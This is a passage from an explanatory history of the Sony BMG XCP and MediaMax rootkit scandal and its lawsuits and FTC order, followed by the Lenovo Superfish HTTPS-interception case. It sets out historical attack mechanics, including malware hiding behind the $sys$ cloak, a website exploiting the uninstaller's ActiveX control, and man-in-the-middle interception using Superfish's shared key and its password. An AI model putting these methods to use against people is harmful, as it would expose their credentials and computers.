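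Gilliat-Smith told InternetNews (*Digging Out Sony's DRM Rootkit*) that his company was working on a version that did not use the rootkit method. But the company did not commit to giving up hiding altogether, according to the title of Tom's Hardware's *Sony BMG's DRM provider does not rule out future use of stealth*.

### Malware behind the cloak

The driver hid anything whose name began with $sys$, and people soon found uses for it. By November 4, players of the online game *World of Warcraft* had worked out how to hide cheating programs from the game's anti-cheat system. On November 10, F-Secure analyzed Breplibot.B, the first malware designed to use the driver to hide itself. It saved itself as $sys$drv.exe and could give attackers control of a computer through a chat network. A version with some bugs fixed appeared the same day.

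F-Secure tested three variants and published the results on November 11.

| State of the computer | What happened to the malware |
|---|---|
| No XCP | It installed but stayed visible |
| XCP installed, cloak active | It failed to install |
| XCP installed, cloak removed by Sony BMG's patch | It installed but stayed visible |
| Malware already running when the user installed XCP | It kept running and became hidden |

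The malware author's mistakes therefore protected anyone who already had the rootkit from these variants. The malware benefited from the rootkit only if it reached the computer before the CD did. MIT Technology Review says the malware did not spread far, although Halderman and Felten knew of at least two malicious programs that exploited the cloak.

Russinovich thought the press had made too much of the risk that malware would hide behind XCP's rootkit, because malware could bring its own. Halderman and Felten pointed out that installing a rootkit in the kernel normally requires administrator privileges. Malware without those privileges could use XCP's rootkit instead, which would hide it even from an administrator. Russinovich answered that such malware could still install a weaker rootkit outside the kernel. He was more worried about the software that XCP was hiding, since almost all software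 has security flaws and people can't update or remove a program they don't know they have.

F-Secure's tools could detect the rootkit by November 1, but the company advised customers not to use them to delete it, because doing so might make their CD drives unusable. The Christian Science Monitor reported on November 9 that Computer Associates, an American software company, had classified the rootkit as a Trojan, a program with a hidden purpose. Most other antivirus companies acted only after the malware appeared. Russinovich guessed that they had been waiting for a real threat so that they could act without getting into trouble with Sony. Schneier thought their silence after the discovery was much worse than their failure to notice the rootkit earlier.

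Microsoft was also cautious at first, but on the weekend of November 12 it announced that it would release a cleaner. The antivirus companies' cleaners removed Aries but left the rest of XCP in place. Russinovich found that all the cleaners he examined removed Aries in a way that could crash Windows.

### Removal tools with their own flaws

Sony BMG had made the same mistake in the patch it released on about November 2 to remove the cloaking. The patch unloaded Aries from memory while Windows was running. If a program was about to run one of Aries's functions at that moment, the processor would jump to memory that no longer contained it, and the computer would crash. The risk was small and could easily have been avoided by deleting Aries's registration and restarting the computer. Russinovich had warned about this in his first post, before the patch came out, but First 4 Internet dismissed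 his warning as "pure conjecture".

The patch was also unexpectedly large, at about 3.5 megabytes. In his next post, Russinovich explained that besides removing the cloak, it installed new versions of the copy-protection software, which the download page did not mention. First 4 Internet then said it had made the page clearer.

Removing XCP completely was harder. Customers had to find a form on Sony BMG's support site and enter their email address and purchase details. They then received a case number by email, filled out a second form, and waited for another email with a link to the uninstaller. The link expired after a week and worked only on the computer used for the second form. Russinovich found that the system identified that computer by its hardware. A company with XCP on 50 computers would have had to repeat the process 50 times. Halderman and Felten found it hard to explain the complexity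 except as a way to stop people from uninstalling.

The second form required an ActiveX control, a small program that Microsoft's browser installs and web pages can then operate. Matti Nikki, a Finnish computer science student, noticed that First 4 Internet's control stayed on the computer afterwards and that any web page could give it commands. The commands' names suggested they could install updates, uninstall software and restart the computer. He built a page that restarted the visitor's computer.

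Halderman and Felten found an even more serious flaw in the update and uninstall commands. Each command took a web address, downloaded a package from it and ran the code inside, and the control never checked whether the address belonged to First 4 Internet. First 4 Internet had signed the control, but the control did not require a signature on the code it downloaded. It did check a number that could reveal a damaged download, but an attacker could calculate the right number for a malicious package. Halderman and Felten took the control apart to work out the proprietary package format, then built a web page that ran harmless code of their own on any computer with the control, without a security warning.

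Filling out the second form could leave a user vulnerable, even if the uninstaller never arrived. In mid-November, Freedom to Tinker advised readers not to use the uninstaller, and Halderman and Jeff Dwoskin released a tool to disable the control. SunnComm's uninstaller for MediaMax had the same flaw. Halderman and Felten suspected that both vendors had avoided an ordinary download so that they could change or withdraw their uninstallers later.

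Sony BMG withdrew the XCP uninstaller and promised a safer one "shortly". MIT Technology Review says the replacement came within a few days, but Russinovich was still waiting for it around the end of November. He thought he could have written one in an hour without the source code.

MediaMax also had the permissions flaw that Burns and Stamos had discovered. Users could correct the permissions by hand, but MediaMax reset them to the unsafe state each time its software ran from a disc. Sony BMG released a patch, but Halderman and Felten found that it could trigger the attack it was supposed to prevent. Like MediaMax's installer, the patch checked the version of a leftover file by loading it, which ran any code that an attacker had put there. Earlier MediaMax uninstallers had the same problem.

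A corrected patch and a new uninstaller came out by December 9. Neither could change the software on discs people already owned, so an old disc could still install the vulnerable version on another computer. Freedom to Tinker called on Sony BMG to recall all MediaMax discs, because the November recall had covered only XCP discs.

### The recall and the anger

On Friday, November 11, Sony BMG temporarily suspended production of XCP discs. By the following week, it had announced that it would recall unsold discs and exchange those customers had already bought. It expressed regret for the inconvenience but did not admit wrongdoing.

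The recall was slow to reach the stores. About two weeks after it was announced, people were still finding XCP discs on sale in Austin, Philadelphia and Chicago, and investigators for the New York attorney general found them in New York City. Many store clerks had not heard of the recall. The XCP player fetched banners from Sony BMG's server, and the researcher Ben Edelman pointed out that the company could use this connection to tell many of the affected customers about the recall directly, but at that point it had not done so.

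Customers were furious, and by November 4 the Van Zant album averaged one and a half stars across 97 Amazon reviews. F-Secure's Jarno felt sorry for the musicians, who had nothing to do with the copy protection. Known attacks using the rootkit had done little damage, so harm does not seem to explain the reaction. People usually complain about security flaws in popular software and install the update. Halderman and Felten suggested three reasons this case was different, though they were interpreting the public reaction and had not surveyed customers.

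One was that people did not expect a music CD to contain software. An email program has to be complicated, so its users accept that it may have bugs. But a CD plays well without software, and buyers saw no reason to accept a security risk to listen to one.

Another was that so much of the harm was deliberate, from the rootkit to the missing uninstallers.

The vendors' efforts to keep their software installed also made their genuine mistakes more damaging. The permissions flaw in MediaMax would have been simple to fix if the discs had not kept undoing the fix. The vendors also wanted to control who could uninstall the software, so they built removal tools that downloaded and ran code from the web. With that design, one missing check was enough to let any website take over the computer.

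## 2005 to 2007: the lawsuits and the federal order against Sony BMG

Texas sued Sony BMG on November 21, 2005, ten days after the company suspended production of XCP discs. State investigators could still buy the discs in Austin the evening before the suit, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Abbott Brings First Enforcement Action In Nation Against Sony BMG* (2005). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued the same day, and consumers filed class actions across the country. By June 2007 Sony BMG had settled with its customers, 41 states, the District of Columbia and the FTC, and none of the cases went to trial.

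### The Texas spyware suit

Texas had passed a Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act that year, and this was the first suit under it. The act prohibits specific techniques. In the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2005), the state accused Sony BMG of three of them:

- changing the name or location of software so that a computer's owner could not find and remove it
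- using random or deceptive names for files and folders to avoid detection
- getting people to install software by misrepresenting that they needed it to play the music

The first two charges concerned XCP's cloaking and false names. The state noted that a disc played equally well after the user deleted Aries, XCP's rootkit driver, so the driver's only purpose was to conceal the rest of the software. On the third charge, the state found that Windows sometimes offered to play a disc before the license appeared, and that Windows Media Player could then play it. After the license appeared, other players no longer worked with the disc.

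Texas asked for $100,000 per violation. In *Texas AG Sues Sony Under State Anti-Spyware Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2005) thought the suit was a weak case for testing a new law and that the attorney general mostly wanted publicity. The charges did not cover the player's contact with Sony's servers, which he had thought was the company's biggest legal problem. They also did not directly cover the difficulty of uninstalling XCP or the risk that malware would use it to hide. He still expected Sony BMG to settle quickly because it had nothing to gain from a long fight.

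A month later the state added charges under its broader law against deceptive trade practices, as Smith (2005) reported in *Abbott Expands Sony Spyware Suit*. It also extended the case to MediaMax, because that program left files on the computers of people who had rejected its license. The case ended on December 19, 2006, with a judgment that both sides had agreed on. It barred Sony BMG from selling CDs with XCP, MediaMax or any other copy protection that hid its files. Texas had requested a penalty of $100,000 per violation. It received $750,000 in penalties and costs, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles Suit over CD Rootkit Software* (2006).

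### The class action

The consumer suits ended up before Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald in the federal court in Manhattan. The *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* had thirteen named plaintiffs, who sued Sony BMG, First 4 Internet and SunnComm. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sony BMG to settle rootkit lawsuits*, plaintiffs in the class actions complained, among other things, that the packaging had too little information about the software and that MediaMax installed about a dozen files before displaying its license. EFF also called the license terms unconscionable, which in law means too one-sided to enforce.

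The parties submitted a settlement on December 28, 2005, two months after Russinovich published his findings. EFF's *Customers Will Get Compensation for Flawed Copy-Protection* (2006) reports that Buchwald gave final approval on May 22, 2006, although later legal documents date the order May 24. The settlement covered almost anyone who had owned or used one of the discs since August 1, 2003, but not Sony BMG's employees, distributors or resellers (BetaNews, *Preliminary Settlement Filed in Sony Suit*, 2005).

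| Protection on the disc | Replacement music | Additional compensation |
|---|---|---|
| XCP | An unprotected CD and MP3 files of the album | $7.50 and one free album download, or three free album downloads |
| MediaMax 5 | MP3 files of the album | One free album download |
| MediaMax 3 | MP3 files of the album | None |

To get the downloads or cash, customers had to confirm that they had run the update or uninstaller for their disc's software, which gave them a reason to fix their computers. Sony BMG also agreed to announce the settlement through the banners in its CD player software, which Ben Edelman had wanted the company to use for the recall.

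EFF, whose lawyers helped negotiate the deal, explained that it was meant for buyers whose computers had not been damaged. Those buyers gave up their claims about poor disclosure and the rootkit. Buyers whose computers had been damaged could still sue over the damage. Sony BMG waived the $5 limit on its liability and the requirement to sue in New York, so these customers could go to a local small claims court. It also dropped license terms that restricted resale of the CDs or took away rights from customers who went bankrupt or failed to install an update.

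EFF preferred quick relief to years of litigation, but settling meant that no court would decide whether selling the rootkit had been illegal. The settlement left state and federal investigations open and entitled every class member to any additional relief that regulators obtained.

Sony BMG stopped making discs with either program. Any new copy protection would need the user's explicit permission, an uninstaller and an outside security review, but these conditions applied only until 2008, according to InformationWeek's *Sony BMG Rootkit Settlement Proposal Submitted To Court*.

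### The states' settlements

California filed its lawsuit and its settlement on the same day, December 19, 2006. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) accused Sony BMG of misleading statements and unfair competition. As part of the unfair competition claim, the state argued that installing the software violated section 502 of the Penal Code, California's law against unauthorized access to computers.

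This was the most far-reaching legal theory in any of the state cases. Sony BMG could have replied that XCP's users had clicked "accept", and the state would have had to show that this did not authorize a driver the license never mentioned. The state would have had an easier case over MediaMax, which installed files before asking for consent and left them there if the user refused.

Californians had bought about 930,000 discs with XCP or MediaMax 5. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006) put the civil penalties at $622,000, about 67 cents per disc, and costs at $128,000. The state had asked for $2,500 per violation under each of two statutes.

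Two days later, 39 more states and the District of Columbia announced a joint settlement for $4.25 million. The agreement, which the Arizona Attorney General posted as *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance* (2018), required Sony BMG to pay the money "to the states" for legal and investigative costs and consumer protection work. Some news reports confused this settlement with the consumer case. InternetNews' *Sony BMG Settles FTC DRM Charges*, for example, described the $4.25 million as a payment in a class-action lawsuit. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Settlement with SONY/BMG to Resolve Secret Software Case* (2006) gives that state's share as $313,000. Including California and Texas, the states received $5.75 million.

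The joint agreement was based on the states' consumer protection laws. The states argued that Sony BMG had left important facts off the packaging, including the cloaking, the copying limits and the lack of an uninstaller. Buyers could discover some of this only after opening the CD, when many stores would no longer take it back. Even buyers who read the whole license saw it too late to help them choose.

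The state settlements also paid for damage, which the class settlement had left to individual lawsuits. Under the joint agreement, people whose CD drives had stopped working could claim $25, or up to $175 if they could document higher repair costs. They had to submit a sworn form and proof of purchase within 180 days. California's settlement offered up to $175 to repair damage caused by attempts to remove XCP.

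California and the joint group banned cloaking in nearly identical words. Sony BMG could not hide files from the normal Windows screens, even if a user could still find them by typing commands. The wording closely fits XCP, whose hidden folder Russinovich had been able to enter from a command prompt. The ban also covered random or deceptive file names.

The joint agreement required an independent expert to test any new copy protection for security flaws before Sony BMG manufactured the discs. The company also had to commission annual outside reviews of its security practices for several years. California's settlement, the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2006), also required an independent security review and an outside check that the license was easy to understand.

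These rules could do little about discs already sold. According to the joint agreement, about 3 million XCP discs were still unreturned a year after the recall began. Customers had bought about that many, so it seems few had returned theirs.

### The FTC's four charges

The FTC announced its own settlement on January 30, 2007, after a 5–0 vote, and made it final on June 28 after a public comment period. Its complaint, which does not contain the word "rootkit," made two charges of deception and two of unfairness.

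The first deception charge was that Sony BMG had implied its discs would work on a computer as CDs usually did, without adequately disclosing their limits. The discs installed software, allowed only three direct copies, and allowed direct music transfers only to devices that used certain Microsoft or Sony formats.

The second charge was that the player sent information to internet servers without telling buyers. The FTC's press release on the settlement, *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*, described this as monitoring people's listening habits. The states' agreement, however, cites an outside audit that found Sony BMG was not using the connection to monitor listeners or collect personal information. The charge did not depend on which description was right.

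The third charge was that Sony BMG had unfairly installed XCP and MediaMax 5 without adequate notice and consent, exposing customers to security risks. The charge did not cover MediaMax 3. According to the states' agreement, nobody had reported a security flaw in that version.

The fourth charge, which covered all three programs, was that customers could not find or remove them with reasonable effort and had spent substantial amounts trying to do so or to stop the harm. The FTC cited the cloaking, XCP's false name in the list of services, and the missing uninstallers.

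The FTC therefore treated the cloaking mainly as an unfair practice, which did not require it to identify a statement that the cloaking had made false.

### What the order required

The FTC order imposed no fine. The FTC generally can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, but it can if a company later breaks an order. The order has fourteen parts, and the first three cover telling customers about copy protection and getting their consent.

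Part I requires Sony BMG to state on the package that software will install, how many copies the buyer can make, and which kinds of devices can receive the music directly. If these facts are on the back, the front must point to them. Part II requires the same information on the screen before anything installs on the hard drive. The user must then click a button clearly labeled as starting the installation, or do something very similar. If the disc won't play on a computer without the software, Part III requires Sony BMG to disclose this on both the package and the screen.

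The on-screen notice must be "unavoidable". The FTC (2007) explained in its letter to the Center for Democracy & Technology that only the first screen of a license appears automatically, so a notice further down would not comply. This addressed Russinovich's worry about one sentence buried deep in a license, at least for Sony BMG's future copy protection.

Parts IV and V cover the player's internet connection. For discs already made, Sony BMG could not use the information the player sent for marketing and had to destroy it within three days. On any disc, the player had to show on screen what it would send, and could send it only after the user clicked to agree. If the music would not play on a computer unless the user agreed, the package had to say so.

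Part VI bans copy protection that prevents customers from readily finding or removing it. It mentions hiding files or folders, giving them random or misleading names, and misrepresenting their purpose. Disclosure does not lift the ban, so Sony BMG could not sell a disc with a cloaked driver even if the label disclosed the cloaking.

Part VII requires a reasonable and effective way to uninstall the software. The record of how many copies a customer has made may remain, because otherwise people could get three more copies by uninstalling and reinstalling the software. The company must disclose that the record will remain, and the record must not interfere with the computer. Sony BMG also had to offer its free uninstallers and the MediaMax security patch for another two years.

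Part VIII extended the exchange program from the class settlement and required Sony BMG to pay each customer up to $150 to repair damage caused directly by trying to remove XCP before the company released its working uninstaller. Customers had 180 days after the order became final to claim.

Part IX required Sony BMG to label leftover MediaMax discs with their restrictions before shipping any to stores. On MediaMax 5 discs, the company also had to state on the label that the CD would create a security vulnerability and where to download the patch. So the FTC allowed Sony BMG to sell a disc with a known security flaw if it disclosed the flaw on the package. This probably mattered little in practice, because the company had already promised the states that it would destroy its wholesale stock of MediaMax discs.

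Parts X to XIII of the order cover compliance. Among other things, they require Sony BMG to keep any test results or complaints that contradict its claims about its copy protection, and to give them to the FTC on request. Under Part XIV, the order runs until June 28, 2027, or for twenty years after the most recent federal complaint alleging that the company violated it, whichever is later.

### Failure to test was not a charge

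During the comment period, the Center for Democracy & Technology asked the FTC to make Sony BMG test all its software for security problems before release, send the agency the results, and fix flaws promptly. The group worried that careless or overly aggressive programming could make customers' computers less secure, and it wanted the order to set a standard for software generally.

The FTC agreed that testing before release was good business practice but refused to add a testing requirement. It had not alleged in its complaint that failing to test was unfair, and it thought the rules on notice, cloaking and uninstalling were enough to remedy the wrongs it had alleged.

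Sony BMG still had to have new copy protection tested under its agreement with the states. But other vendors could not conclude from the federal case that untested software was illegal in itself.

The center also wanted the cloaking ban to cover music that Sony BMG sold as downloads. The FTC had found no evidence that the company cloaked anything in its downloads and had no reason to expect it to start, so it limited the ban to CDs. If Sony BMG did cloak software in downloads, the agency could bring a new case. The FTC accepted only one small change, which clarified in Part I that Sony BMG could put all the disclosures on the front of the package.

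### Is disclosure enough?

The Los Angeles Times' *Rootkits Be Gone* criticized the FTC for allowing a record company to sell CDs that wouldn't play on a computer unless the buyer installed software that disabled some of the computer's functions. It called a label on the package "not much of a remedy", since fans who wanted a band's new album would have to accept whatever came with it. This objection is serious because competition works poorly for albums. Someone who dislikes one laptop's software can buy another laptop, but usually only one record company sells a particular album.

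The FTC's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, defended disclosure as a way to let customers decide whether to buy and install a restricted product. New Jersey's attorney general, Stuart Rabner, said that music producers had a right to protect their music but had to inform consumers about the software. The states' agreement took no position on whether limiting copies was proper. If regulators had banned the limits, they would have had to decide how much copying a record company must allow, which is a separate question from whether it had deceived anyone. A label on the package also addresses the states' complaint about timing, since customers can see it before they buy the disc.

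I find the disclosure approach more convincing for copying limits than for security flaws.

Buyers can understand a limit of three copies, but few can judge how dangerous a security vulnerability is. A vulnerability on a shared computer also affects people who never saw the package.

The Los Angeles Times expected the cloaking ban to have more effect than the labels. Copy protection is easier to find and defeat when users can see it, so the ban made it less attractive to record companies. Halderman and Felten's work suggests that the companies lost little from the ban, since users could get around XCP even when it was cloaked.

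Nobody found out how well labeled discs would have sold. According to EFF's *FAQ on the Sony BMG settlement*, Sony BMG eventually stopped putting any DRM on CDs sold in the United States. It had already given up copy-protected CDs, at least temporarily, after the scandal broke, so the FTC's order did not cause that earlier decision.

### What a settlement can prove

In the consent order, Sony BMG admitted only the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction over it. The FTC said it had "reason to believe" that the company had broken the law, which is the standard for bringing charges. The order was not a court ruling and did not establish that the charges were true.

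The other settlements have the same limitation. California's is titled "Final Judgment" and a court can enforce it, but the parties agreed to it before anyone presented evidence, and it contains no admission. The joint state agreement also disclaims any admission, as well as any approval of Sony BMG's conduct by the states. Buchwald approved the class settlement without a trial on the claims.

The FTC's order binds Sony BMG and its successors, but not other vendors. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(m), the FTC can sometimes seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already ruled unlawful in a case against someone else, but this doesn't apply to consent orders like Sony BMG's. Another vendor could learn from the order what the FTC was likely to charge and what it would accept in a settlement, but not whether a court would uphold the charges.

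Sony BMG would have had some arguments if it had fought the FTC's case. It could have disputed that the injury was substantial, because known attacks using the rootkit had done little damage. The FTC could have answered that its policy treats a significant risk of concrete harm as substantial injury, and that customers had already paid for repairs. Sony BMG could also have argued that people who clicked "accept" had consented to the installation. A court would then have had to decide how much a license can leave out before that consent becomes invalid.

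## 2014 to 2015: how Superfish read encrypted traffic on Lenovo laptops

Lenovo began selling laptops with VisualDiscovery in August 2014, seven years after the FTC's order against Sony BMG became final. (Lenovo has said it began in September.) The program was unrelated to music copying, but as with Sony BMG, the trouble began with what a large company wanted from a small supplier.

### Ads in every browser

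Superfish already had an advertising program called WindowShopper. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, VisualDiscovery was a version of WindowShopper that Superfish modified to meet Lenovo's requirements. The most important was that ads appear in several browsers, including any the customer installed after buying the laptop.

The simplest design for an advertising program is a browser extension, an add-on that works inside the browser and sees pages after the browser has decrypted them. EFF (2015) thought an extension would have been safer, though still risky. But each browser needs its own extension, and Lenovo could not add one to a browser the customer had not downloaded yet. A program that handles web traffic outside the browser works with any browser.

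To read encrypted traffic, Superfish used a tool licensed from another company, Komodia. The CERT Coordination Center, a group that publishes warnings about software flaws, explains in *Komodia Redirector with SSL Digestor fails to properly validate SSL* (2015) that other developers could build this tool, which Komodia called an "interception engine", into their own products. Superfish told Lenovo that it was using Komodia's tool and warned that antivirus companies might flag or block the software. The FTC alleged that Lenovo approved the tool without asking for more information. Although Superfish had not warned of a security flaw, Lenovo had good reason to ask what the tool did, because antivirus companies usually flag programs that behave like malware.

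When Lenovo reviewed the program, its engineers made sure that it did not store customer information and that users could opt out, chief technology officer Peter Hortensius said (Callaham, *Lenovo CTO says company 'messed up' enabling Superfish on its laptops*). He said they "just flat-out missed" that the way the program worked could leave laptops open to attack.

Customers who later sued alleged that Lenovo and Superfish began talking in early 2014 and agreed to share profits that June, although some Lenovo executives had expressed concern. *In re: Lenovo Adware Litigation* (2016), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarizes these allegations without ruling on whether they were true. Lenovo called the relationship "not financially significant" in a statement reprinted in MSPoweruser's *Lenovo Releases Official Statement On Superfish Issue*. If so, Lenovo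 took a large risk with its customers' security for little money.

Halderman and Felten thought Sony BMG probably did not know exactly what it was licensing. Lenovo had less excuse, because it had asked for the feature that led to the interception, and Superfish had told Lenovo which tool it would use.

### A visit to the bank

In February 2015 the security researcher Chris Palmer bought a Lenovo Yoga 2 Pro for $600 at a Best Buy store in the San Francisco area. When he visited Bank of America's website, the certificate had a signature from Superfish, not from VeriSign, the issuing authority he expected, Ars Technica reported. The security engineer Filippo Valsorda describes how Komodia's tool did this (Valsorda, in *Komodia/Superfish SSL Validation is broken*). For a customer logging in to the bank, it worked as follows:

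1. The customer types the bank's address, and the browser tries to open an encrypted connection. VisualDiscovery's proxy, a program on the laptop that relays web traffic, intercepts the attempt.
2. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the bank. The bank sends its real certificate, which contains the bank's public key and VeriSign's signature.
3. The proxy copies the certificate, including the bank's name, but substitutes a different public key. It signs the copy with the private key that belongs to Superfish's root certificate.
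4. The browser receives the copy and checks the signature. It finds Superfish's root certificate among the ones the laptop trusts, so it accepts the copy and shows a secure connection.
5. The customer enters a password. The browser encrypts it and sends it to the proxy, which decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to the bank. The bank's replies come back the same way, and the proxy can insert ads into any page before passing it on.

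The customer could have discovered this by opening the certificate's details and reading who had signed it. Marc Rogers, another security researcher, pointed out in *Lenovo installs adware on customer laptops and compromises all SSL* (2015) that few people do that when the browser reports no problem.

Google's Chrome browser had an extra safeguard called certificate pinning, which accepts only particular issuers for particular websites. It did not stop Superfish because Google had designed Chrome to ignore pinning when a certificate leads back to a root that someone has added to the computer. Google made this exception because firewalls and content filters rely on such roots to inspect traffic.

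The browser's padlock also covered only the connection inside the laptop. In their February talk *Superfish*, Rogers and Valsorda (2015) showed that the proxy offered websites some obsolete encryption methods with 40-bit keys for the connection across the internet. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough for a modern computer to try them all. A well-run bank would have chosen a stronger method, but the customer had no way to check whether it had.

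All this decrypting and encrypting took time. The FTC cited a test by Superfish itself in which VisualDiscovery slowed downloads by almost 25 percent and uploads by about 125 percent. (A speed cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the second figure presumably means that uploads took 125 percent longer.)

### What the program saw and what it sent

The proxy handled everything that passed between the browser and the web, including passwords, Social Security numbers, medical information and email. It sent much less to Superfish. The FTC listed the data sent as the address of each page the user visited, the text next to images on shopping sites, the name of the store, the laptop's IP address, and an identifying number Superfish had assigned to the laptop. The laptop also contacted a Superfish server whenever the user turned it on or off, according to the US government agency CISA's alert *Lenovo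 Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*.

The FTC alleged that Superfish could have started collecting more information at any time. Customers, most of whom had never heard of the company, would have had to trust it not to. The FTC did not allege that Superfish had collected anyone's bank password.

Even the smaller set of data was more than Lenovo admitted. Its first public statement said that the technology did not "record user information" and that every session was independent. Because each laptop had a fixed number, Superfish could have linked the owner's visits into a browsing history. The FTC alleged that Superfish stored the data but did not say whether it had linked visits in this way.

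### Certificates that should have failed

On a laptop with VisualDiscovery, the browser never received the website's own certificate, so the proxy had to check whether it was valid.

Komodia had planned for certificates that failed the check. The proxy still copied and signed them, but first added "verify_fail" to the website's name. For EFF's website, for example, the browser would receive a certificate for verify_fail.www.eff.org. This did not match the address the user had asked for, so the browser showed a warning, but about the mismatched name rather than the original problem with the certificate.

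However, a certificate can cover several addresses. The extra ones go in a field called Subject Alternative Name, and a browser accepts the certificate if any name matches. Valsorda found that the proxy changed only the main name and copied the alternative names.

An attacker could therefore create a certificate that listed the bank's address as an alternative name and sign it with their own key. The certificate would fail the proxy's check, and the proxy would change the main name, then sign the copy with Superfish's trusted key. The browser would find the bank's address among the alternative names and show a secure connection. The attack worked against every product that used Komodia's tool, and the attacker did not need to steal a key or know which product the victim had.

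This was probably a mistake, because Komodia would have had no reason to add the "verify_fail" label if it had wanted invalid certificates to pass. But browser developers had spent decades getting these checks right, and EFF thought that replacing their work without painstaking security audits was "a recipe for disaster".

EFF also looked for evidence of real attacks. Its Decentralized SSL Observatory collected the certificates that volunteers' Firefox browsers received. EFF found over 1,600 that Komodia's software should have rejected but had caused browsers to accept without warning, including certificates for Google, Amazon, HSBC, Wells Fargo and superfish.com. EFF thought some of the sites had probably misconfigured their certificates, but that this was unlikely to explain all of them. The search could not prove that anyone had been attacked, and it covered other products that used Komodia's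 tool as well as VisualDiscovery.

### One key for every laptop

Certificate authorities such as VeriSign guard their private keys closely, because anyone who has one can make a trusted certificate for any website. Superfish could not keep its private key from customers, because its proxy signed certificates on the laptop as people browsed and needed the key there to do it.

Superfish put the same key on all the laptops. The danger would have been much smaller if each laptop had created its own, because a thief who copied the key from one laptop could have used it only against that laptop's owner. Palmer confirmed that two machines shared a key by comparing his new laptop with another person's. EFF's Observatory had received 44,000 certificates from VisualDiscovery, all signed by the same root.

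The password protecting the key was "komodia". Rob Graham, head of Errata Security, told Ars Technica that he found it in three hours. The FTC says researchers cracked it in less than an hour. A stronger password would not have protected the key for long, because VisualDiscovery had to unlock the key to use it, so the laptop had to contain the password.

Graham said he could now intercept Lenovo owners' encrypted communications "while hanging out near them at a cafe wifi hotspot", according to Threatpost's *Lenovo Superfish Certificate Password Cracked*. Suppose someone opens their bank's website at the café, and an attacker has routed the laptop's traffic through the attacker's computer. That computer answers with a certificate in the bank's name, signed with Superfish's key. Valsorda noted that the proxy did not reject certificates signed with its own key. It therefore accepts this one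 and makes its usual copy of the certificate, and the browser shows a secure connection. The attacker can read the password and pass it on to the real bank, so the customer sees their own account as usual.

An attacker could also use the key to sign malware. The PKI Consortium (2015), an industry group, pointed out that Superfish's root certificate was valid for software as well as for websites. Rogers warned that a virus could therefore be signed to look like a Microsoft program.

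The attacker had to intercept traffic between the laptop and the website, so not everyone on the internet could carry out the attack. It is unclear whether anyone did. Some customers told the FTC about fraud on their bank accounts and credit cards within months of buying their laptops, but the agency's complaint did not trace any of it to VisualDiscovery.

The password also led researchers to other products. By late February, Rogers and Valsorda had counted 14 that used Komodia's tool, including parental controls and security software. Each had its own key, protected by the same password. Some also contained rootkits.

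### The pop-up and the opt-out

VisualDiscovery was not a rootkit, and users could find and uninstall it in the Windows Control Panel. It was otherwise easy to miss because it started automatically, had no icon on the desktop or in the system tray, and did not appear in the Start menu's program list. The customers who sued alleged that Lenovo's website listed other companies' preinstalled software but left out VisualDiscovery.

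The first time a customer visited a shopping site, a single pop-up appeared. Its text, which Lenovo had helped write, included the claim that VisualDiscovery "lets you discover visually similar products and best prices while you shop". The pop-up had a small opt-out link at the bottom. Clicking anywhere else, even on the "x" that closed the window, opted the customer in.

The pop-up did not mention that the program would intercept encrypted connections or send browsing data to Superfish. It linked to a privacy policy and a license, but the FTC alleged that these did not disclose this either.

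Opting out stopped the ads but not the interception. Lenovo's engineers had confirmed that an opt-out existed, but apparently not what it turned off.

Uninstalling the program removed the proxy, so the browser went back to checking websites' certificates itself. But Superfish's root certificate stayed on the laptop, and the browser would still trust any certificate signed with the shared key. Someone who had removed VisualDiscovery in 2014 because the ads were annoying had no reason to suspect anything was left. Lenovo's first removal instructions did not mention the certificate, so Rogers published steps for deleting it by hand. Firefox keeps its own list of trusted roots, which users had to check separately.

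Valsorda built a web page called Badfish to test for the flaw. The page tried to load an item from an address whose certificate was signed with Superfish's key. A normal browser would block the item, so if it loaded, the laptop was vulnerable.

### Five months of complaints

Customers began complaining almost as soon as the laptops went on sale. According to the lawsuit, an IT manager at a major bank told Lenovo in mid-September 2014 that VisualDiscovery was installing a fake root certificate and intercepting secure communications. The FTC describes a report that month from a security researcher, possibly the same person, about problems with encrypted websites.

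Lenovo said it responded by having Superfish use its servers to turn off the interception of encrypted sites. Superfish also wrote a second version of VisualDiscovery that left encrypted sites alone and had no root certificate. Lenovo began installing this version in December, according to the FTC, or in November, according to the lawsuit. Lenovo did not update the laptops that already had the first version, and it kept shipping them. More than 750,000 people in the United States bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, and over half of them got the first version.

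On January 21, 2015, a customer posted on Lenovo's forum that Superfish had installed a root certificate, and showed how it tampered with the connection to a bank. Later that month Mark Hopkins, who helped run the forum, wrote that Lenovo had "temporarily removed" the program from its consumer laptops, according to Rappler's *Lenovo pre-installs Superfish adware into its new computers*. He gave pop-ups as an example of its problems. Superfish also shut down the servers that supplied the ads. But Palmer still got a certificate from Superfish in February, so neither the shutdown nor the earlier change had stopped the interception on his laptop.

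The story spread on the evening of Wednesday, February 18, when Mike Shaver, an engineer at Facebook, tweeted about the interception (Engadget's *How could Lenovo miss its Superfish security hole?* (2015)). Palmer bought his laptop that evening, and by the next morning Graham had shown how to use the key. EFF's Observatory had been receiving Superfish certificates since October, but most security researchers had not noticed the problem.

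### From "no evidence" to "our miss"

Lenovo's account of the risk changed several times in two days.

| When | What Lenovo said |
|---|---|
| February 19, first statement | It had investigated thoroughly and found no "evidence to substantiate security concerns" |
| February 19, within hours | It deleted that sentence |
| February 19, Hortensius to The Wall Street Journal | Security researchers were "dealing with theoretical concerns" |
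| February 19, revised statement | It apologized for "causing any concern" and would address "any possible security issues" |
| February 20 | It had not known about the vulnerability until the day before, and "this was our miss" |

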